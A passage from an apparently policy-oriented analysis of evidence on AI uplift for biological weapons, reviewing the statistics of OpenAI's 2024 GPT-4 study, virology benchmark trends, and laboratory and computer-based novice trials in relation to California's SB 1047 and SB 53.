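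People in the internet-only arms faced disqualification if they used any generative AI, including the AI answers built into search engines. *STREAM (ChemBio)* lists such use as a common problem in uplift studies, because it gives the comparison group some of the help the study is meant to measure. The students were monitored less strictly than the experts, whose screens a proctor watched in person, and about half the students used language models every day outside the experiment. Any cheating by students in the internet-only arm would have made GPT-4 look less useful than it was.

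A Gryphon virologist graded the answers against detailed rubrics without knowing who had used GPT-4. A second outside expert confirmed the scores, and OpenAI also checked them with an AI model. The table gives the average difference between people with GPT-4 and those without it.

| Outcome | What it measured | Experts | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (1–10) | Whether the answer had all the key steps | +0.88 | +0.25 |
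| Completeness (1–10) | Whether it had the details needed to carry them out | +0.82 | +0.41 |
| Innovation (1–10) | New approaches to the task | No trend, low scores throughout | No trend, low scores throughout |
| Time | Minutes per task | No evidence of a saving | No evidence of a saving |
| Self-rated difficulty (1–10) | How hard the task felt | No significant difference | No significant difference |

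The completeness scores are harder to interpret than the accuracy scores. OpenAI pointed out that language models write long, detailed answers, while people searching the web don't always write down everything they find. Some of the gain in completeness may therefore reflect longer answers rather than better access to information.

The experiment can't separate the effect of expertise from the effect of the safeguards, because the experts who got GPT-4 used a version that did not refuse, while the students used the standard one. The larger gain in accuracy among experts therefore doesn't establish that GPT-4 helps them more than beginners. The students were not really beginners either. OpenAI found them more educated and experienced than it had expected, with a median age of 25, and declined to draw strong conclusions from their results. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) describes a later experiment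 on the same five stages that avoided the difference in versions by giving both experts and novices either the internet, the standard GPT-4o or a research-only version of it.

### How wide the intervals are

OpenAI's text gives no confidence intervals for these averages, but they can be roughly reconstructed from footnote C. There, OpenAI says that if it had tested only total accuracy, without adjusting for its other tests, "this difference would be statistically significant". OpenAI used one-sided tests, which can detect only an improvement and need a smaller gap for significance than the usual two-sided tests. With 25 people in each arm, the gap has to be at least 1.68 standard errors.

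If the footnote holds for the experts, the standard error of their 0.88-point gain was at most 0.88 / 1.68, or about 0.52 points, and the 95% interval was at its widest about −0.2 to 1.9 points. If the students' scores varied as much, the interval for their 0.25-point gain would be about −0.8 to 1.3. OpenAI's text gives no similar information about completeness, but with the same spread of scores, the intervals would be about −0.2 to 1.9 for the experts and −0.6 to 1.5 for the students.

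The data are also consistent with experts and students gaining equally in accuracy. Their gains differ by 0.63 points, and the standard error of that difference could be as large as 0.74.

### From 0.88 points to "at most a mild uplift"

OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 "provides at most a mild uplift" in accuracy and that the uplift was "not large enough to be conclusive". The average gains were less than one point on a ten-point scale. OpenAI tested each outcome on each task for each group, and none of the differences was statistically significant after it corrected for the number of tests.

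OpenAI also tested whether more people reached worrying scores with GPT-4. It treated an accuracy score of 8 or more as a level for increased concern, although only a 10 meant that a participant had everything needed for that stage, and counted the people who reached 8 in each group. On almost every task more people did so with GPT-4, but again none of the differences was statistically significant. A threshold of 7 gave similar results. Except on the ideation task, too few people scored 9 or 10 for those thresholds to be useful. When OpenAI added up the high scores across the five tasks, the experts' gain was still not significant, though OpenAI described the effect sizes as "moderately large".

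The words "at most" in the summary suggest an upper limit, but 0.88 is only an estimate, and the experts' true gain could have been nearly two points. The data therefore don't show that the gain was at most mild. OpenAI also had no standard for what counts as mild, since it said that nobody yet knew how much extra access to information would be dangerous.

### What 25 people in each arm could detect

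The formula used for the RAND study gives the smallest true difference that a comparison of two arms of 25 will detect 80% of the time at the usual 5% level:

(1.96 + 0.84) × √(1/25 + 1/25) ≈ 0.8 standard deviations.

If the standard deviation of the experts' average scores was about 1.9 points, the highest value consistent with footnote C, then 0.8 standard deviations is roughly 1.5 points. The gain OpenAI observed was well below what the experiment could reliably detect. OpenAI acknowledged that its sample allowed "only very large effect sizes to be detected".

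Correcting for multiple tests makes an effect even harder to detect. OpenAI used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests. OpenAI does not state that number, but five outcomes on five tasks in two groups make 50 tests. If it corrected for all 50, a result had to reach the 0.1% level. The table shows how this affects a comparison of 25 people with 25 others.

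| Test | Smallest difference detected 80% of the time | Chance of detecting a true gain of half a standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| One two-sided test | 0.8 standard deviations | 41% |
| One one-sided test | 0.7 | 54% |
| One-sided, corrected for 10 tests | 1.0 | 18% |
| One-sided, corrected for 50 tests | 1.2 | 7% |

Half a standard deviation is close to the smallest effect that footnote C implies for the experts' total accuracy. If GPT-4 had given experts a gain of that size on every task, each corrected test would have missed it about 93% of the time. The lack of any significant difference is therefore roughly what one would expect whether GPT-4 helped moderately or not at all.

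A larger sample would have introduced more people to information about creating biological threats, and OpenAI deliberately kept the group small. Detecting a difference of half a standard deviation 80% of the time takes about 64 people in each arm, or 256 in total, with one two-sided test, and about 500 in total with a one-sided test corrected for 50 comparisons. If OpenAI had named one main outcome in advance, it could have run a much more sensitive experiment with the same hundred people.

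*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026), a proposed framework for uplift studies, sets a stricter standard. It argues that a missed danger is worse than a false alarm and recommends at least 95% power. With 95% power, two arms of 25 can detect only a difference of about one standard deviation or more. The laboratory trial in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reported only about 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of success on its core tasks.

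### The dispute over the correction

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and professor emeritus at New York University, argued soon afterwards that OpenAI had used the wrong test. He wrote that the Bonferroni correction is for researchers who make many comparisons without a clear hypothesis and report whichever one looks interesting, whereas OpenAI began with the obvious question of whether access to a language model makes people more accurate. He said that a simple t-test on the combined accuracy scores would have answered it, and that footnote C implied a significant result. He thought OpenAI had probably under-reported the risk by accident.

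OpenAI does not seem to have answered him publicly, but its report contains most of a defence. It measured five outcomes and did not name total accuracy as the main one. If GPT-4 made no difference to anything, 50 independent tests at the 5% level would produce at least one false alarm 92% of the time. Choosing a significant test after seeing the results removes the protection that the 5% level is supposed to give. OpenAI also warned readers against relying on significance at all, because the usual methods guard against false positives, while false negatives are the greater danger in an early-warning test.

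Marcus has the stronger argument about the choice of test. Accuracy is the outcome closest to OpenAI's stated aim, and a strict correction across 50 comparisons makes little sense for a test meant to give early warning. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* warns that Bonferroni corrections can hide real risks, and recommends that researchers publish both corrected and uncorrected p-values, along with effect sizes and confidence intervals. OpenAI put its most informative result, the uncorrected one for total accuracy, in a footnote and gave no figure for it.

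The uncorrected result is weaker than Marcus made it sound, though. It is significant on a one-sided test, but the footnote does not give the margin, so it might have failed the more common two-sided test. OpenAI could have avoided this uncertainty by committing to one test before collecting the data, as Marcus recommended for a follow-up with a larger group of experts.

Two of his supporting arguments are weaker. On each of the five tasks, more experts reached the 8-point threshold with GPT-4 than without it, and he compared this to five coin tosses all coming up tails, which happens one time in 32. But the same 50 experts did all five tasks. If a few stronger researchers landed in the GPT-4 arm by chance, they would raise its results on every task, so luck would produce this pattern more often than one time in 32. The same problem affects a remark he quoted from an academic friend, who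 expected a "massively significant" overall effect because nine of the ten comparisons across both groups favoured GPT-4.

He also pointed out that 4 of 25 experts with GPT-4 reached the threshold on the formulation task, compared with 1 of 25 without it, and suggested that experts were four times as likely to succeed with the model. But if GPT-4 had made no difference, random assignment would have put at least four of the five successful experts in the GPT-4 group about 17% of the time. These numbers are too small to establish a fourfold difference, though, as he said, it is worth following up.

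### Walsh on the design, and OpenAI's part in it

Walsh, who had also criticised the RAND study, objected to OpenAI's scoring rule. A participant who missed an early step got no credit for correct later steps in that part of the answer, so someone with one early error could score about the same as someone who knew almost nothing. OpenAI reasoned that a real attempt would also fail at that point. The rule is realistic, but it probably makes scores more erratic, which lowers the experiment's statistical power. It could also hide help that GPT-4 gave with the later steps.

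Walsh also thought that OpenAI had used a single threat scenario, which might not represent others, but by OpenAI's account each task involved a different agent and process. A weakness of the design is that the five tasks were unconnected, so participants did not have to produce a coherent plan, as RAND's teams did. A high score on every task would not show that a participant could have produced one.

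His third point was about funding. If AI companies fund studies of their own models, people will suspect a conflict of interest, but a non-profit or university may not have access to unreleased versions such as the unrestricted GPT-4 that OpenAI gave its experts. OpenAI designed this experiment, ran it, analysed the results and wrote the summary, while Gryphon wrote the tasks and rubrics and graded the answers blind. Gryphon's role protects the scores from bias better than it protects the conclusions, because OpenAI made the decisions that made the result look milder, such as correcting for many tests and choosing the words "at most".

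OpenAI had reasons to prefer a mild result. It sold GPT-4, and policymakers were already considering rules for such models. OpenAI (2024) wrote to Wiener on 21 August to oppose SB 1047. But it also published footnote C, its raw data and a long list of limitations, which a company trying to hide the result would probably not have done. It kept the tasks and rubrics secret for safety reasons, so outsiders could check its arithmetic but not the quality of its questions.

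### Reassurance or early warning

Most of the press found the result reassuring. *GPT-4 Biothreat Risk is Low*, a summary by the education company DeepLearning.AI, reported that GPT-4 posed "negligible additional risk" and was "barely more helpful than the web". Anders (2024), in the Semafor news report *GPT-4 only makes it slightly easier to create a bioweapon, OpenAI says*, called the result good news, "sort of". Gizmodo was more suspicious, writing that OpenAI, under pressure from policymakers, wanted to ease concerns about its models. The Decoder, in *OpenAI explores how good GPT-4 is at creating bioweapons*, considered the findings preliminary at best because the GPT-4 in the experiment could not browse the web or use other tools.

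The opposite reading came from the footnote. A news report quoted in the blog post *OpenAI says there's only a small chance ChatGPT will help create bioweapons* said that GPT-4 had given "all participants" a statistically significant advantage in total accuracy. The footnote doesn't specify a group, and the claim is unlikely to be true of the students alone, because their gain of 0.25 points would be significant only if their scores varied less than a third as much as the footnote allows for the experts. The post also repeated the finding that GPT-4 had brought students up to the experts' internet-only level on magnification and formulation. OpenAI advised against comparing the two groups, though the finding sounds like a warning about amateurs.

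GPT-4 made no significant difference in the corrected tests, but the difference was significant before correction, as footnote C reports. Both results accurately describe the same hundred people. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* lists the study under "no statistically significant uplift", which is correct but leaves out the direction of the difference and the uncorrected result.

The data support a modest version of the warning better than they support the reassurance. GPT-4 without its refusals probably helped trained biologists give somewhat more accurate answers, with a best estimate of a little under one point on a ten-point scale. For students using the standard model, the data are compatible with a small loss, no effect or a gain of more than a point. Calling the effect "negligible" is too strong for either group. But the study doesn't support the claim that GPT-4 made an attack more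 likely, because OpenAI measured answers to written questions and had no way to convert a point of accuracy into a probability of harm.

OpenAI had set a score that counted as worrying for one person, but it had not decided in advance how many more people had to reach that score to set off its tripwire. Without that rule, which OpenAI listed among the problems it still had to solve, the experiment could not have given a clear warning even if the gains had been larger. In the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI asked AI models long-form questions about the same five stages and had another model grade the answers. This method is cheaper and exposes no new participants to dangerous information, but it has no internet-only group, and the 2024 report had argued that fully measuring access to information requires human participants.

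In California, either side could have used the result. The test in the first version of SB 1047 was whether a harm would be "significantly more difficult to cause" without the model. An opponent could have pointed out that GPT-4 saved its users no time and did not make the tasks feel easier. OpenAI also reported that dangerous information was easier to find online than it had expected, and that a lack of laboratory access and expertise was more likely to hold an attacker back. Those findings would have supported Lofgren and Eshoo's case for controls on physical tools. A supporter could have cited the experts' accuracy scores and footnote C. Because the experiment could not rule out a gain of nearly two points among experts, a supporter could also have argued that a developer could hardly have based the "positive safety determination" in the bill's early text on it.

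## Whether tests of 2023 models could speak for later ones

No model in use in 2024 reached SB 1047's size threshold, so the RAND and OpenAI experiments could not refute the bill's premise. The finding that GPT-4 gave biologists little help did not show what a model trained with ten times as much computation would do. Wiener's "warning signs" had the same weakness, because hints in smaller models could not confirm that a larger one would be dangerous. Both sides were extrapolating, though opponents seldom said so.

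In June 2024, staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection judged it "possible, but unlikely" that GPT-4 would cause a critical harm, though they conceded that a model's size might prove a poor guide to its danger. The industry coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce had gone further in a letter that the California Senate Judiciary Committee excerpted in April, arguing that small models could pose greater risks than large ones and predicting that the bill's thresholds would be obsolete within a year.

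### What would justify an extrapolation

To forecast from small models to large ones, a legislator needs a trend measured the same way on successive models, and the measure has to be relevant to the harm.

The 2024 experiments, one by RAND and one by OpenAI, used different tasks and scoring, so their results could not show a trend. Repeating OpenAI's experiment on the next model would not have helped much. Each estimate of the experts' gain had a standard error of up to half a point, so the difference between two estimates would have a standard error of about 0.7 points. The comparison could reliably detect only a change of at least about two points, more than double the gain OpenAI observed with GPT-4.

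Whether better models lead to more harm is a separate question. In the bicycle example, a chatbot's marks on a mechanics' exam could rise every year without any more novices managing the repair, because a seized bolt stops them. A null result can hold for later models if it has a similar explanation. OpenAI's view that laboratory access and expertise are bigger obstacles than information is one such explanation. If it is right, and larger models only add information, the same obstacles will remain. This would have been a better argument for opponents than the null results themselves, but it fails if later models can also supply some of the expertise.

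### The Virology Capabilities Test

Written tests of knowledge are easy to repeat on every new model, so they provide the trend across models that uplift trials lack. The test most relevant to the Californian debate appeared in April 2025, seven months after Newsom's veto. Time reported that researchers from the Center for AI Safety, the MIT Media Lab, the Brazilian university UFABC and SecureBio, a pandemic-prevention non-profit, had built it. The Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm had co-sponsored SB 1047, so one of the four organizations had an interest in the result.

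The Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions about practical laboratory work in virology, many of them about why an experiment went wrong. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #52*, virologists with doctorates wrote and checked the questions, aiming for ones that a web search would not answer. They wanted to test tacit knowledge, which people usually learn by working in a lab. The test leaves out overtly hazardous material.

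Each question offers four to ten statements, and an answer is correct only if it selects every true statement and no false ones. Expert virologists with internet access scored 22.1% on questions from their own specialities, according to the survey *Reasoning4Sciences* (2026). *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), which used tests in the same format, reports that experts in such baselines usually have 15 to 30 minutes per question and may use any resource except language models and colleagues.

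OpenAI's o3, then the best model, scored 43.8%. It beat 94% of the virologists on the questions each of them had answered, and all but one of the leading models beat the expert average. *Biological weapons development*, an independent tracking page from TakeOverBench, lists o1 (December 2024) at 35%, o3 (April 2025) at 44% and Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) at 48%. In April 2026 SecureBio tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with its biological content filters off. The model scored 52.0%, the highest SecureBio had measured, and became the second model, after Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, to outscore every expert who had taken the test.

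The trend is real, at about one point a month since o1, though it has slowed since o3. But the marking rule may exaggerate the gap between models and experts. Suppose every question had six statements and a candidate judged each one independently. Someone who was right about 78% of single statements would get all six right about 22% of the time, which is the experts' score. Someone who was right about 87% of the time would score about 44%, like o3, and 90% would give roughly GPT-5.5's result. On this simplified picture, raising accuracy on single statements from 78% to 90% more than doubles the score.

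The same arithmetic bears on the dispute over whether models gain abilities suddenly. Lofgren and Eshoo had cited a paper by Schaeffer and colleagues against that idea. The paper argues in part that all-or-nothing marking can make steady improvement look like a jump. The virology scores fit that view because they rose without a dramatic leap. A steady rise also favours Wiener's argument from warning signs.

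### Other biology tests, and the saturation objection

Results on easier tests cover a longer period. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* compares models since early 2023 with human experts on published biology benchmarks, including general biology exams, questions on laboratory protocols and a test of knowledge relevant to weapons. In early 2023 the models mostly scored below the experts. By the time of the article, models about two years newer than those RAND and OpenAI studied scored above the experts and had close to perfect marks on most of the tests.

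SecureBio has also written harder tests similar to the virology one. The next table compares the pre-release GPT-5.5 with the best of 13 open-weight models, which anyone can download, in Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Reflection AI develops open-weight models and included its own, Beam.

| Test | Expert reference | GPT-5.5, April 2026 | Best open-weight model, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
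| Virology, full test | 22.1% | 52.0% | Not tested |
| Virology, text-only questions from a revised version | 21.1% | No comparable figure | 56.4% |
| Molecular biology methods | 33% | 56.2% | 59.3% |
| Laboratory work with high-concern human pathogens | 31% | 64.7% | 61% |
| Advanced biology, free-form answers | 14% | 53.2% | 47.9% |

The columns are only roughly comparable, because SecureBio and Reflection AI did not always use the same edition of a test and most experts answered only questions in their own fields. But the models score well above the experts in every row. All 13 open-weight models beat the expert reference on the pathogen test, and the weakest scored 48.3%.

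Safeguards make the scores of successive models harder to compare. Claude Opus 4 refused over 90% of the questions on the pathogen test, and these tests usually count a refusal as a wrong answer. A company that adds safeguards can therefore lower its model's score without reducing what the model knows. The most cautious models may look less knowledgeable than they are, which matters for a law about models that somebody might later modify to remove the refusals.

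Epoch AI's main complaint was that most of these benchmarks had saturated, meaning that models scored too near the top for the results to show differences between them. The Virology Capabilities Test was the exception. Saturation hides further progress, so a saturated test would understate the ability of a model that had gone far beyond it. It doesn't by itself mean that the scores exaggerate the models' ability.

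The objection is stronger as a doubt about what the tests ever measured. If models have been close to perfect on biology exams for a year or more and virology is still hard for an untrained person, the exams probably missed whatever makes it hard. Harder questions only partly solve this problem. The five best open-weight models all scored 60% to 61% on the pathogen test. They may all have learned the same published material and be unable to answer questions that go beyond it, or some of the remaining questions may have debatable answers. Reflection AI cautioned that its virology scores do not measure successful laboratory work or how much a model improves a user's performance.

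SecureBio's staff seem to share some of this doubt. They have published a dashboard of scores from nine companies over more than three years, partly to notice when a test saturates, and SecureBio reported that scores were still rising. But in *2025 in Review*, Mueller and Donoughe (2026) described the team's recent work as an effort to get past the question "does the model know biology" and ask whether a model expands people's ability to do harm. Donoughe had helped write the virology test.

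### What the international review concluded

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reviewed this evidence in February, with advice from a panel nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. It succeeded the review that Newsom's working group had relied on. Bengio had supported SB 1047, though the panel gave only technical feedback and did not endorse any policy.

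The review concludes that AI systems now match or exceed experts on many tests of knowledge relevant to biological weapons, but that "substantial uncertainty" remains about how this affects the risk in practice. A chart in the review plots the best score at each date as a percentage of the expert baseline, and the lines for several tests approach or pass 100%. The data come from reports by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which tested the models they sell.

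Bengio and colleagues wrote that earlier uplift studies had found no effect or a small one, generally without statistical significance. They thought that the samples were small, that the participants may not have been representative, and that the studies had "quickly become outdated" as models improved. These criticisms all apply to the January 2024 experiments, but they don't show that later models give more help. For that, the reviewers turned to newer controlled studies and benchmarks, which they took to suggest that models can help substantially more than the internet alone, though they said larger studies are needed to confirm it. Much of that newer evidence comes from a developer's own trial.

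Bengio and colleagues also explained why the uncertainty has lasted. Testing how well AI helps people make a weapon may break national security law or the treaties that ban such weapons, so researchers study harmless stand-in tasks. Much of the relevant data is secret. Evaluators usually test one system at a time, whereas an attacker could combine several. For these reasons, Bengio and colleagues could not say whether existing tests overestimate or underestimate the risk, and they reported a continuing debate about whether AI mainly helps novices or people with expertise.

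### Whose forecast has held up

The supporters' 2024 forecast that models would keep improving has held up better on tests of knowledge. Anyone who used the null results to predict what models would know in 2026 would have been badly wrong. Few opponents put such a prediction in writing, though. Lofgren complained in August 2024 that there was "little scientific evidence", and later models' scores don't show that this was wrong at the time.

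Amodei made a more specific forecast, that models might fill in all the missing pieces of an attacker's knowledge by mid-2026. The virology test was meant to measure roughly that kind of knowledge, and by April 2026 the best model SecureBio had tested still failed 48% of the questions. The human experts failed 78%, however, and a failed answer may contain one mistake among several correct judgements. Amodei was right that models would gain more of this knowledge, but no score on the test corresponds to "all the missing pieces".

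The industry's objection to the size threshold has held up too. OpenAI introduced GPT-4.5 in February 2025 as its largest model yet, but it scored 28% on the virology test, according to TakeOverBench. OpenAI's o1, released two months earlier and trained to reason at length before answering, scored 35%. Bengio and colleagues also found that improvements increasingly come from techniques applied after initial training, such as letting a model use more computing power while it works on an answer, although larger training runs still help.

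Neither Californian bill would probably have covered Beam, which scored 52% on the text-only virology questions, against 21.1% for the experts. Its pretraining used 23.8 trillion tokens, or fragments of text, with 23.4 billion parameters active at a time. At six operations per active parameter per token, a common rule of thumb, that comes to about 3 × 10^24 operations, a thirtieth of the 10^26 threshold in both bills. Four weeks of further training on about 10,500 chips could have multiplied that figure several times, but probably left the total below the threshold.

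## Whether help on paper becomes help in the laboratory

Beam was scored on its answers to written questions, and the January 2024 experiments also tested only written work. RAND's judges scored plans, and a virologist graded answers for OpenAI. SB 1047 referred to the "creation or use" of a weapon and SB 53 refers to its "creation or release", which somebody has to carry out by hand, with living material that may die or fail to grow. If a model improves people's answers but the same people still fail in the laboratory, the written studies overstate the danger.

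Little direct evidence on this question existed while California was debating. Hong and colleagues wrote in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* that public studies of hands-on laboratory work had been rare and either very small or short. Most of the argument was about a concept from the study of skills.

### Tacit knowledge

Tacit knowledge is skill that people learn by doing and find hard to put into words. A bicycle mechanic can feel when a bolt is tight enough, but a manual can only tell a beginner not to overtighten it. In *Tacit Knowledge*, an essay for the Golden Gate Institute for AI, Olvera argues that delicate laboratory procedures depend on muscle memory and sense memory, which people learn from mentors at the bench. Written instructions also leave out local conditions, such as the equipment and reagents at hand, so a procedure that works in one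 laboratory often needs adjusting in another. On this view, a model trained mostly on text can pass on only what somebody has written down, which isn't enough for a novice to succeed.

In a later essay, *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*, Olvera calculated that an attacker who must get through seven steps in a row, with a 50% chance at each, has about a 0.8% chance of getting through all of them. Olvera thought that models help substantially with the first step, finding materials, and much less with the rest, which are physical. Even if a model made the first step certain to succeed, the overall chance would only double, to about 1.6%.

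By the same arithmetic, a model that raised the chance of success at every step from 50% to 60% would raise the overall chance to 2.8%, more than three times the original figure. The calculation also assumes one try per step, though a patient attacker could repeat a failed step. So the argument depends on whether models help at all with the physical steps, which can't be determined from a definition of tacit knowledge.

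The boundary between tacit and written knowledge can also shift. Revill and Jefferson have argued that information and communications technology has already worn away some aspects of tacit knowledge. For example, a beginner can now watch a video of a technique that a textbook could only describe.

### The reply from Brent and McKelvey

Brent and McKelvey went further and called it a mistake to assume that biological weapons require tacit knowledge. They posted their paper in June 2025, three months before Newsom signed SB 53, and RAND published it that December. They argued that what makes a technical project succeed can be put into words, so a model can teach it. One of their examples was a Norwegian ultranationalist who did complex chemical work to build a bomb. They also asked three 2024 models about a demanding laboratory procedure and judged the instructions accurate. They concluded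 from this that models could already guide a motivated user towards a weapon.

The bomb-maker's case shows that one determined person can manage difficult technical work, but not how many others tried and failed. He also worked with chemicals, which behave more predictably than living things. The conversations with the models are evidence about the quality of the advice, but the two people who held them had the expertise to recognise a good answer, and nobody then tested how often beginners succeeded with the instructions. Their argument makes it unsafe to assume that a lack of tacit knowledge will stop an attacker, but it does not measure how much a model changes an attacker's chance of success.

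### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Active Site, a non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran the experiment needed to test both arguments. One of its organisers, writing for METR (2026), said the question was whether a novice could use AI to do laboratory tasks that they could not otherwise do. Supporters of SB 1047 had earlier cited a warning about autonomous copying from METR, which is also a non-profit.

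The team recruited 153 people with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half studied a biological subject. Everyone had four hours of training in using chatbots before an independent statistician randomly assigned 76 to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The companies' safety classifiers, which block dangerous requests, were off.

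For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants came to a stocked laboratory for four hours a day. They had five tasks: pipetting, cell culture (keeping cells alive and growing), molecular cloning (assembling pieces of DNA), virus production and a final measurement. The staff gave them goals but no instructions, so they had to find their own methods and choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try again as often as they liked. The people who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

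The team had named its main outcome in advance, which OpenAI had not done in 2024. The outcome was completion of the three middle tasks, called the core sequence. In the model group, 4 of 77 people (5.2%) completed it, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the internet group. One more finisher in the model group would have made the rates nearly equal, and two more would have given that group the higher rate.

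So few people finished that the result provides little evidence about small or moderate effects. With 5 finishers in the internet group, the model group would have needed about 13 for the benefit to be statistically significant under the team's test. The 95% interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models may have cut the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubled it.

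The result is more informative in percentage points. A rough interval for the difference runs from 10 points worse with the models to 7 points better. The team had planned the trial assuming that 18.8% would finish with the internet and 40.4% with models, and a survey of subject experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. The data rule out gains that large. A doubling remains possible only because the completion rate with the internet was so low.

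Cell culture is thought to depend heavily on tacit knowledge, such as judging the health of cells by eye, but in the trial 42 of the 76 people with only the internet managed it without a teacher. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. These results suggest that tacit knowledge is less of a barrier than sceptics had supposed, at least for some tasks, which supports Brent and McKelvey on that point. But if novices can learn a skill from free videos, less of the risk is due to AI.

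The models may have helped with cell culture. In the model group, 53 of 77 people completed it, and they succeeded about six days sooner on average than the comparison group. The difference in completion narrowly missed significance (p = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, the difference was significant, with 51 of 64 completing it in the model group and 40 of 64 in the comparison group. That result is weaker evidence because people decided whether to keep attending after they knew which group they were in. If the models affected who dropped out, the remaining groups were no longer comparable.

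### What "about 1.4 times" means

Because so few people finished the harder tasks, Hong and colleagues ran a further analysis that they had not planned in advance. They combined the results from all five tasks in a statistical model that allowed for differences in difficulty between tasks and in skill between people. It estimated that, on a typical task of this kind, a novice with a chatbot is 1.42 times as likely to succeed as one without. The 95% credible interval, the range in which the analysis puts 95% of the probability, runs from 0.74 to 2.62. (Its upper end matches that of the earlier interval by coincidence.)

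If 20 out of 100 novices would complete a task with the internet alone, the estimate implies that about 28 would complete it with a model, but the interval allows anything from 15 to 52. Both no effect and a doubling are well within that range. The analysis puts the probability that the models help at all at 85.5%, which leaves about one chance in seven that they make no difference or hinder the novices. "No significant uplift" and "probably a modest uplift" are therefore both correct descriptions of this result.

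The combined estimate is positive even though the model group did slightly worse on the main outcome. The gain in cell culture probably accounts for much of that result, because most of the information comes from the easier tasks, where many more people succeeded. For the core sequence, the estimate is 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35.

The team also split the tasks into steps and counted how far people got. The model group was ahead at 21 of 22 steps. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, the team's summary for general readers, gives the count as 16 of 17. Both counts are weaker evidence than they look because the steps are not independent. Anyone who reaches the fifth step has passed the first four, so an early lead is counted repeatedly. The figures suggest that models help people get started, which Olvera's arithmetic would count as help with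 the early steps, but it is still unclear whether they also help people finish.

### Novices at a computer

In the same month another group reported a much larger effect. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, by Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI, SecureBio and two universities, describes a trial in which novices worked on biology problems entirely on a computer, spending up to 13 hours on the longest ones. Ten people without scientific backgrounds answered written questions, alternating between using models and using only the internet. Another 47 people, who had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, did coding and design tasks, each with either models or only the internet.

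The headline result was that novices with models were "4.16× more accurate", with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87. That figure is an odds ratio, which is larger than the ratio of success rates. Average accuracy rose from about 5% to a little over 17%, or roughly 3.5 times, which is the fairer figure to compare with the 1.42 from the laboratory trial and is still much larger.

| Outcome | Trial | Internet only | With models |
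|---|---|---|---|
| Core laboratory sequence completed | Active Site | 6.6% | 5.2% |
| Cell culture completed | Active Site | 55.3% | 68.8% |
| Virology questions | Zhang and colleagues | 5.1% | 27.7% |
| Questions on laboratory work with human pathogens | Zhang and colleagues | 10.4% | 41.3% |
| Long virology design task | Zhang and colleagues | 58.2% | 53.4% |

Newer models can't explain the difference, because participants in both trials used much the same ones, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. The main reason is probably that a written test scores only the answer. A novice can copy the model's answer and score well without understanding it, and the researchers found that participants' responses often seemed to contain text from the models. On most of the tests, the best model working alone scored higher than the novices using it. In the laboratory,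 people have to carry out the advice themselves and notice when something has gone wrong.

The baselines also differed. The question-writers for the virology test had aimed for problems that a web search would not solve, so the internet group could hardly score at all, and any source of good answers would look impressive. At the bench, the internet group had YouTube. The one task in Zhang's trial where models made no difference fits this explanation. The researchers had given everyone the key published paper, and with it the internet group did at least as well as the group with models. (The researchers also left out part of the instructions for that task by mistake, so it is a shaky guide.)

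Novices using models outscored experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores, but the experts had spent only 15 to 30 minutes on each question, and the novices' written answers all came from ten people. Even with so few people, a fourfold gain on written work is unlikely to be due to chance.

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that non-experts were almost five times as likely to write a feasible protocol for a difficult laboratory procedure with models as with only the internet, according to *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*, a December 2025 news article in Transformer. AISI tested feasibility in a real laboratory, so the result rests on more than a grader's opinion, but the non-experts themselves produced only a document. AISI also said that novices can succeed at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help, but some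 of Active Site's novices succeeded without one, so the size of the difference matters more than the fact of success. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, AISI cautions that knowledge is "far from sufficient" for a model to match the laboratory support that a researcher with a doctorate can give.

### Bad advice and unskilled hands

The records of the Active Site trial suggest that novices were held back by the models' errors as well as by their own lack of laboratory skill. Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior researchers, said in Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that the models often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". Molecular cloning begins with a design problem that a person can solve at a desk, and the models often got it wrong. Participants with models asked for materials sooner than those without, but were no more likely to ask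 for the right ones.

For *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (November 2026), Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and colleagues re-examined the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks from that task. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the model group as choosing suitable materials. Only 12 of them succeeded, about one in five, which suggested that poor bench skills were the problem. But many of the 56 had asked for several options at once, and the notebooks showed that a lot of them then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had both the right materials and the right method in their final attempt, so the success rate at the bench may have been as high as 12 in 29, or 41%.

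The researchers, from SecureBio and RAND, concluded that the models' mistakes explained part of the poor result. They also found that 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes and handle badly worded questions better. They expect later trials to show more uplift.

The recount is convincing about where people failed. But the 41% is an upper estimate, because the people who worked out the right design may also have been the more careful workers. The recount also covers only the model group, so it cannot show how much the models helped or hurt compared with the internet. The prediction about 2026 models is reasonable, but it depends on the quality of the advice. Better advice would have removed one obstacle for 31 of the 60 people who requested materials. Seventeen of the other 29 had a workable design and still failed.

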